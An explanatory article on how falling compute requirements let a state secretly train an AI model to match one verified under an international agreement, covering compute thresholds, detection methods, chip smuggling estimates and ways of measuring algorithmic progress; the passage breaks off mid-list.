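# How algorithmic efficiency gains shrink the compute an undeclared rival AI system needs

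## Why a verified model can be matched by one nobody declared

Algorithmic efficiency gains are improvements in training methods and data that let a developer build an AI model of a given ability with fewer calculations. Several proposed international agreements on AI would have rival states limit what they train and check on one another by tracking specialised chips, since the most capable models have so far needed very large numbers of them. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls each year, a state that intends to cheat has to hide fewer chips.

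Suppose two states, A and B, agree to let each other's inspectors examine their most capable models. A's inspectors test B's declared model and confirm that it refuses to help break the agreement. Meanwhile, B has trained an equally capable model without those refusals at a site it never listed, and B's ministries act on that model's advice. The inspectors' report is correct but of no use to A, because it doesn't cover the model B relies on. The declared model is a verified model, meaning one that a rival state has had the right to inspect under an agreement. The secret training is an undeclared training run, or shadow training run.

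*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four jobs: confirming that declared models came from the training their owners describe, confirming that those models have the required properties, accounting for the work done in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. B's secret site defeats only the last of these, and the other three can still be done perfectly. Much current engineering covers only those three. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a declared cluster and the outside world, and excludes undeclared computing power from its scope.

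### Why inspectors count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip speed to how fast the car goes. A small cluster can perform as many operations as a large one if it runs for longer.

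For language models there is a handy rule: training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Each parameter costs roughly two operations per token when the network makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (In designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

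Analysts convert operations into hardware using H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power as a given stock of AI chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training, and a well-run project might get 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would finish training the example model in about seventeen days, and 1,000 would take nearly six months.

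Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for measuring total training compute, so even that figure is somewhat uncertain. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A secret project must hide its failed experiments too, so the published figure for a finished model can understate how much computing B must conceal.

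It would be better to look inside the model and see what it is for, but nobody can yet do this reliably. A trained network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and researchers cannot read its aims from them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding models, towards work that should help with safety immediately or within about eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Testing behaviour from outside also has gaps. Lindsey reports a growing worry that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms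 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage, and that inspectors must first confirm that they have the right model.

Chips are easier to deal with because they occupy buildings, draw power and come from a small number of factories. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a current sensor around the supply of a single graphics processor and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and ordinary use. A detector trained only on permitted work then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. Scher and Thiergart describe a register that such measurements could support, in which a data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors confirm the entries, and the owner shows that too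 few chip-hours remain for a violation. Both the detector and the register work only for chips that inspectors know about.

A secret project is also largest during training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, observes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Once B has the weights, it can copy them, and A cannot reliably confirm that B has deleted every copy. Inspectors who miss the training run will have a much harder time finding the resulting model.

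### The legal threshold and the detection limit

The legal threshold is easy to confuse with the detection limit. The legal threshold is the amount of compute at which lawmakers choose to require reporting or licensing, or to prohibit training. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The detection limit is the smallest undeclared training run that monitoring would reliably find, regardless of the legal threshold. It depends on satellites, informants, power records and how well the other side hides the run, so it can't be set by treaty.

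In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compiled the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. Four would make training illegal above a set level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Based on a single open analysis, they also judge that outside observers can mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't try to hide them.

The proposed compute limits do not match what satellites can be expected to detect. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, thirty-five times the strictest proposed limit of 10²⁴. A hundred H100-equivalents, which fit in a shipping container, would reach that limit in less than ten months. A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore forbid a great many runs that satellites could not be expected to notice. Violations of a ban at 10²⁷ would be easier to spot,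 because a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to reach the limit, so a violator would have to build something much bigger and more visible. However, so high a limit would also leave B free to do a great deal legally below it.

The agreement protects A only while matching the verified model takes more compute than B could keep undeclared. The legal threshold is not part of this comparison. Better monitoring strengthens A's protection by reducing the compute B can hide, while efficiency gains weaken it by reducing the compute B needs.

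### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic efficiency gains as reductions in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. The usual name, "algorithmic progress", is slightly misleading because much of the improvement may come from cleaner and better-chosen training text. The efficiency factor is how many times less training compute a given capability needs after one year. Published estimates range from about 3 to about 60.

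Part of that spread comes from people measuring different things. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, separates two of them. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Analysts can measure it fairly directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms and data to capabilities that no model has yet reached. It is much harder to measure, because it requires knowing how well the methods of 2012 would have done with today's compute. Nobody has run that experiment, so researchers approximate the result by training families of small models with old methods and extrapolating.

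The two rates can differ because a follower has advantages that the leader lacks. The follower knows that the goal is attainable, often has some idea of how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for B's secret project, since B wants to match a model that already exists.

A commenter on Scher's post suggested separate figures for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini and for catching up with models such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. If B trained its declared model wastefully, the compute it used overstates what a second such model would need, even if no better methods have been discovered since. A careful inspector would therefore start from the least compute that could have produced the verified model.

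### Cheaper training for followers and for leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, for the richest actor as well as everyone else.

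Both effects fall out of a simple equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted to data on real models:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability on a common scale, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer using the same compute as last year gains Δb in capability, which is the performance effect. A developer who only wants to match last year's capability needs less compute by a factor of exp(Δb/k), which is the access effect. The equation assumes that k is the same for small and large training runs, which is convenient but doubtful.

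Pilz and colleagues illustrate the sequence with three actors and a "Capability X" that none of them has at first. As training gets cheaper, the largest investor reaches X, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then, the largest investor has moved well beyond X.

However, inspectors do not count dollars, and Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar. They report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall that reflects both better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations B needs, while cheaper hardware only lowers the price of those operations. Counting in FLOP separates the two effects.

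### Three targets for a secret project

How much B gains from all this depends on what its secret project is trying to reach.

B might be trying to match a verified model that stays frozen, as it would if both states had paused development. The access effect then helps B without any offset, because each year's efficiency gains reduce the compute B needs to match the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related case in which the target stands still and the pursuer's compute grows. Two countries pause with the follower six months behind. If the follower breaks out of the pause on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74 months, although the gap in capability has not changed. The numbers are illustrative, and the catch-up time falls because chip stocks grow (compute in the model doubles every six months). Falling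 compute requirements would shorten it further.

B might instead want to keep level with a declared frontier that moves, which is much harder. Suppose the declared projects use a hundred times as much compute as the hidden one, and everybody has the same algorithms. Then b cancels out of the equation above, and the hidden model trails by k times the logarithm of 100. Efficiency gains that everyone shares do nothing to close this gap. With the average k that Ho and colleagues found, the gap is about 0.77 units on their scale, or some seventeen months at the recent pace of the frontier. This estimate is rough because k is very uncertain.

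Commercial followers usually do worse than this because leading companies keep their best methods to themselves. B's government, however, oversees both the declared project and the secret one, and can give the secret project the declared project's code, data and staff. The assumption of equal algorithms is therefore more realistic here than in an ordinary market.

The lead can also stop mattering. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, where further improvement brings little practical benefit. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Near a ceiling, the follower catches up in practical terms because the leader's further gains make little difference. In direct contests, however, a slight edge may take most of the reward.

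Finally, B may want one fixed dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon or automating AI research, rather than parity. Barnett analyzes this case and argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Efficiency gains weaken both conditions. They allow dangerous models to be trained below the legal threshold on monitored chips, so governments must lower the threshold, and they also allow such training on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were eventually enough, limits on compute would probably be unworkable. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also raises the possibility that states will be unable to monitor all the compute that matters.

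Rapid progress in declared models does not protect against undeclared rivals, except to the extent that better models help with defence. Inspectors know roughly how much compute a frozen verified model took to train. But if no model has yet reached the dangerous capability, they do not know how much compute it would require before any efficiency gains.

### What counts as a match

"Just as capable" can mean several things, and the compute B needs depends on which one A is worried about. The simplest is an equal score on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near the top on an easy one. Developers can also tune a model to the test. Epoch AI warns that this would make efficiency gains look larger than they are, because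 the new model, which uses less compute, matches the old one on the test questions but falls short elsewhere.

A broad index is more reliable. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into the single scale used above, on which GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. But a single score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a set of programming tasks than its score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

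State A presumably cares whether the hidden model is as useful as the verified one for the task it fears, not about either score. The compute needed for that could be higher or lower than an index suggests. It is higher if tests overstate what low-compute models can do, or if the task requires many copies running at once, since B must then hide the chips to run them. It is lower if a specialized model is enough. Pilz and colleagues mention that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of what OpenAI used for the general-purpose GPT-3 in the same period.

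## Estimating how much compute could stay undeclared

### Converting chips into training runs

An H100-equivalent running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the training compute available to a hidden cluster is roughly

training compute ≈ H100-equivalents × years × 1.26 × 10²² FLOP

Sixteen chips, which fill two ordinary AI servers, give about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Half a million chips give about 6 × 10²⁷. The example model from earlier, which needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take sixteen chips thirty years and half a million chips about eight hours.

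The conversion from chips to training compute is accurate only to within a factor of about two. If half the chip time goes to experiments and failed runs, the largest finished model gets half the compute. Training in a less precise number format could roughly double the compute, because the H100 handles it about twice as fast. These errors matter less than the uncertainty about how many chips B could hide, since estimates of that number differ by a factor of ten or more.

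### What published proposals prohibit

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes four proposals with numerical limits on compute. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, but its limit is not necessarily the amount of compute that could stay undeclared. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Aguirre. Some limits apply to the total operations in a training run and others to the speed of a cluster. The table converts cluster speeds into numbers of chips, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

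| Proposal | Training run prohibited above | Training run regulated above | Cluster prohibited above | Cluster regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
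| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

"Regulated" means monitored in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and licensed in the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The Scher draft would also require registration of clusters above 16 H100s, and it adds a separate ban at 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model.

The limits on clusters and on training runs work together, because a slow cluster takes a long time to complete a large run. Sixteen H100s pass the 10²² FLOP level in about eighteen days but need five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. An owner who stays just below the registration rule therefore can't complete a prohibited run quickly. Aguirre's numbers leave less margin, because a cluster just under the 100,000-chip ban would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months.

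These are all legal thresholds, so they don't measure what A would find. Two of the four proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include none of the policies for finding hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten looked for. Their limits could still be useful, since most chip owners obey the law and a court can punish those who don't. But a government that has decided to cheat would ignore the limits, so A would have to find that government's chips.

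### Production and sales records

New chips are easier to account for than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines the factories depend on. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if they could not. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

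That search would start from incomplete records. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, analysts had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are listed under China as a whole and about 3.4 million under smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. By the conversion above, a million chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year.

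Knowing who owns the chips is also different from knowing where they are. Analysts working from public sources had located sites holding only 15 percent of the chips, although they were looking only for large sites.

If A is the United States and B is China, smuggling makes the records less reliable for the country where A would most want them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users, some through universities.

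A smuggled chip may sit openly in a commercial data centre that any inspector could visit, and its owner may only have wanted to buy a product that American law put out of reach. But smuggling makes a declaration harder to check, because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and between 1.5 and 2.8 million once smuggled chips are included. If China had declared 1.5 million at that point, the declaration would have matched the low end of the range, and up to 1.3 million could have been missing without contradicting the estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also finds that estimates of the national total vary widely, and recommends that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers.

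### Satellites and power meters

A large data centre is visible mainly because of its cooling. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and turn nearly all of it into heat. Removing that heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. That much cooling is unusual on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey of American commercial buildings in which 43 percent of those above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

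The oddity disappears as the site shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Power | What an outside observer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 100 MW | a very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | about 10 MW | heavy cooling equipment on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
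| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | about 0.1 MW | ordinary commercial air conditioning |

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are a small sample on which to base a treaty. A better program or a patient analyst might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. The test also used data centres whose owners had made no particular effort to hide them.

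A can use satellites without B's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check because building permits and company announcements are not enough by themselves. Aircraft take sharper pictures from better angles, but B can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records can show whether a site draws a steady load around the clock, as a training cluster does, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to examine one at a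 time. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a data centre of that size. The electricity records belong to utilities under B's jurisdiction, so A would see them only with B's cooperation.

### Inspectors, informants and spies

On-site inspection is the most thorough method, but inspectors must first know which site to visit. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison provide for challenge inspections, in which one side demands prompt access to a place it suspects. Such visits can confirm a suspicion that began with a satellite image, a discrepancy in sales records or a tip.

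B could also carry out an undeclared training run in a declared data centre, on chips that A has already counted. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with the chip-hours it used, so that auditors can check how much computing went into making models more capable. They argue that with extra safeguards the error would stay near 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a state with two million declared H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 120,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest site in the table above. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme for disclosures by companies, and inspectors with continuous physical access might do better. Even so, an estimate of undeclared compute that counts only secret buildings may be too low.

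Informants can reveal undeclared compute regardless of a site's cooling equipment. People have to buy, install and repair the chips and write the training code, and any of them may talk. Five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers. This method is also weaker for small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Its reach depends on how a particular government treats informants, so it is difficult to express as a number of chips.

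Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, has limited use for detecting training runs because their distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the cluster, and little of it leaves the site. Sensors for vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site but are of little use for searching a country.

The detection methods fail for different reasons, so a site that escapes one may not escape the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out an actively hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of this range would be difficult to conceal. On this public estimate, the most compute a single determined opponent could use undetected in a one-year run is somewhere between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The upper end is slightly above even the two bans set at 10²⁷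 FLOP.

### Training spread over several sites

Those figures assume that the hidden chips are in one place. Training has usually required this, because the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step and need very fast connections. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each work on a copy of the model for many steps and combine their results only occasionally. Google DeepMind developed one family of such methods, called DiLoCo. In tests on models with billions of parameters, a later version called Streaming DiLoCo reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Prime Intellect used an open version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters.

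These models are small compared with the ones a treaty would cover. If the methods work as well at larger scales, the detection limit for one building no longer limits the whole project, and A has to estimate how many chips B could keep across all its undeclared sites. One proposal is to regulate unregistered clusters by their total memory as well as their speed. Each group of chips must hold a copy of the model and the working data for training, so a memory limit would restrict how large a model small groups could train in this way.

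Dividing a project among many sites makes each one harder to find than a large site would be, but it also gives A more sites to find, so the project as a whole may be no harder to detect. If each of a hundred sites has an independent 2 percent chance of discovery in a given year, A has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of them that year, and one site may lead investigators to the others.

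### The estimate in Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed public estimate of how much compute could stay undeclared. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence under a set of policies called Plan A. The AI Futures Project recommends these policies and presents their consequences in the scenario as predictions.

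Under Plan A, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose writer contributed to the scenario, reports the forecasters' estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The scenario still assumes a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

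The two figures answer different questions. The scenario's supplement on covert projects asks what China could divert if it began a competent effort one year before the deal, while the United States carried out Plan A's policies competently. The forecasters estimate how much compute China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their answer is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with 80 percent confidence. In the scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the percentages convert as follows:

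| Quantity | Share of world total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Project assumed in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips left over if investigators locate 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

The 1.5 percent that investigators would fail to locate is thus close to the most that the forecasters think China could divert. The project in the scenario is a third the size of their median estimate. That estimate does not account for the chance that the United States discovers the project later, which may explain part of the difference.

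Astral Codex Ten also describes the result as confidence that at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips are at audited sites, which is a much stronger claim than the same one about the world's chips. Epoch's figures, together with the count of chips worldwide, suggest that China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that were still true in 2029, China would have 20 million H100-equivalents, and a diversion equal to 1.4 percent of the world total would be 14 percent of its stock. The 1.4 percent figure is small partly because the world total includes all the chips in America.

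The estimate depends on the scenario's assumption that American policy is competent. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, says in *Plan A*, a post about further research, that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The range from 200,000 to 2.8 million is for 2029, after several years of rapid growth in the number of chips. In late 2025, 0.25 percent of the world's chips would have been about 50,000, a number that Koopmanschap and Barten also could not rule out.

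Half a million H100-equivalents could perform 6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, six times the highest limit in any of the four proposals. If the forecasters are roughly right, a covert project could exceed all of those limits in its first year. The declared projects in the scenario would still have hundreds of times as much computing power.

### Worn-out chips and exposed projects

Hidden chips wear out, and B could not easily replace them under an agreement that tracks new production. One critic of the scenario argues that most graphics processors break after about five years of use. If so, half a million chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations before they failed, and the project would have to reach its goal with that much compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters expect a covert project to need more than a decade, so wear could be a serious obstacle.

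The evidence on chip lifetimes is thin, though. The Institute for Progress reports that past generations of AI chips were used for frontier training for roughly four years, but this measures how long they stayed competitive rather than how long they worked. Companies stop using a chip for frontier work when a better one comes out, while a covert project without access to better ones would keep its old chips running. Such a project would also be hurt less by gradual failures than by all its chips failing at the same age. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 59 percent would still work after five years and 35 percent after ten.

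The same critic puts the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70 percent. This estimate assumes that the great powers have already dismantled the chip supply chain, and so have shown that they take the danger very seriously. Exposure could bring a military strike on the site, and a government that expected one might not start the project. The scenario's forecasters also consider it very likely that the United States would eventually detect a project of 500,000 chips, but they are less sure of this without new technology such as reliable lie detectors.

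Others reply that fear of AI does not remove the temptation to cheat. Two frightened governments will agree on a lower limit, but each can still gain an advantage by going somewhat above it. The strength of that temptation depends on how likely exposure seems, and B may judge this differently from A.

The longer a project runs, the more likely it is to be exposed. With a 20 percent chance of exposure each year, it would have a 33 percent chance of remaining secret for five years and an 11 percent chance for ten. A smaller cluster is harder to see, but it takes longer to complete a given training run, which gives informants more time. The supplement's standard is unambiguous evidence, but A might have good reason to suspect a secret site, and might demand an inspection or prepare to leave the agreement, well before it could prove a violation to anyone else.

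### Running the hidden model

A finished training run gives B a file of weights. To use them, B also needs chips for inference, which means running the trained model. Barnett's point that a few processors are enough holds for one copy of the model. One copy is enough for some purposes, such as answering a series of questions about a weapon design. Automating a research programme or advising a whole government would take many copies running at the same time.

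Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. At 10 percent of peak speed, an H100-equivalent would produce about 500 tokens a second. If one copy writes 50 tokens a second, each chip supports ten copies on average (in practice, several chips share the weights and serve a larger group of copies). The 10,000 chips that trained this model in seventeen days could then run 100,000 copies.

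For a model with a trillion active parameters, the same chips could run about 10,000 copies, and a covert project with 500,000 chips could run about half a million copies. Long documents and conversations would reduce these numbers considerably. A cluster large enough to train a model in a few months can usually run many copies of it, so limited inference capacity is unlikely to stop a project that has already trained a model. It would constrain B more if B wants to keep training on the same chips, or if it stole the weights and never had a training cluster.

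B can also exchange one kind of compute for the other. A less thoroughly trained model can often match a better one if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and a checking procedure selects the best. Suppose, for illustration, that the verified model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 10¹² per token. Suppose also that B can get the same results from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by spending ten times as much on inference. The smaller training run saves 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and each token's worth of output costs an extra 9 × 10¹². The saving lasts for 10¹³ tokens, which is what about 6,000 copies would write in a year at 50 tokens a second. If B needs fewer copies than that, the smaller training run reduces the total amount of compute it must hide. If it needs more, training the better model is cheaper. (The lower efficiency of inference would bring the crossover below 6,000.)

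A detection limit stated only as the size of a training run can give false comfort, because a system trained with less compute can sometimes compensate by producing many answers and selecting the best. This helps when there is a dependable way to recognise a good answer, such as running a computer program's tests, but much less with tasks like strategic advice.

Inference has also been getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running language models on standard benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of competition between sellers and better hardware. To remove these effects, they looked at models with openly available weights, which many companies can offer at close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining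 improvement, about threefold each year, to better algorithms.

The remaining factor is inferred from prices, so it could still include changes in profit margins or in how fully companies use their chips. It also applies to fixed benchmark scores, and a cheaper model with the same score may not be equally useful. If the factor does carry over to the work B cares about, a group of copies that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. Satellites would probably notice a 10,000-chip site, at least if nobody is hiding it, but a 1,100-chip site would look much like a supermarket from above.

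## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

A hidden cluster that cannot train a match for the verified model this year may be able to in two or three years. How soon depends on the efficiency factor, which some studies report as a halving time. A halving time of T months gives an efficiency factor of 2^(12/T), so eight months means 2.8× a year and two months means 64×.

Developers rarely retrain old models with new methods to measure the difference, so researchers estimate the gains from existing models. Some fit one equation to hundreds of models. Others pick a level of ability and fit a trend line to the few models that set new records for reaching it with the least compute.

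### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a well-known scaling law and added the passage of time:

L = E + (A / N^α) exp(−pt) + (B / D^β) exp(−qt)

- L is the loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better.
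- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- A and B set how much loss comes from having too few parameters and too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these losses shrink as N and D grow.
- t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates p and q describe how quickly better methods reduce the two losses when N and D stay the same.

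The halving time follows from rewriting the middle term as A / (N exp(pt/α))^α. After t years of progress, a model with N parameters does as well as one with N × exp(pt/α) parameters would have at the start. The multiplier exp(pt/α) reaches 2 after T₁ = (α/p) ln 2 years. For data, the same reasoning gives T₂ = (β/q) ln 2. Training compute is about 6ND, so the savings in parameters and data multiply, and the halving time for compute, T, satisfies 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂.

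Suppose, for illustration, that α and β are both 0.04, p is 0.014 and q is 0.028. The number of parameters needed then halves every two years, and the amount of data needed halves every year. With both reductions, the compute needed halves every eight months.

Ho and colleagues collected data on more than 400 language models, 231 of which had the necessary details. The scores, all on three standard collections of text, came from about 200 papers and from 25 models that they tested themselves. They tried about 90 variants of the equation and compared them by repeatedly leaving out one model, fitting each variant to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing one. They found that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a fall of nearly 3× a year. This estimate covers only pre-training.

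The central estimate has stayed near eight months, but the published range has widened a lot. The abstract of an early version of the paper gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year, based on the preferred equation alone. The abstract of the version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. For that interval, Ho and colleagues pooled the results of many variants, so it also includes uncertainty about which equation is right. The early version had a pooled interval too, 1.5 to 17.6 months, but not in its abstract. Epoch AI, the research group behind much of this work, adds that the wider interval uses updated data, and that the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code that barely changed the numbers.

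The figures policymakers read depend on which version is cited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study. This range matches the interval in the early version, and its upper end is about a tenth of the upper end in the conference paper.

Even the central rate becomes hard to believe over long periods. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold saving, larger than any Ho and colleagues observed in their data. They suggest this is because hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for such a fall to show up later. But they also warn that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones.

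### Drawing a line at one level of capability

A scaling-law fit averages over all levels of performance, so nobody has to choose one. In exchange, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, it needs a lot of good data and assumes a formula that is unlikely to be exactly true. The alternative assumes less:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score on an index of benchmarks.
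2. List every model that reaches it, with its release date and training compute.
3. Go through the list in date order and keep only the models that used less compute than all earlier ones.
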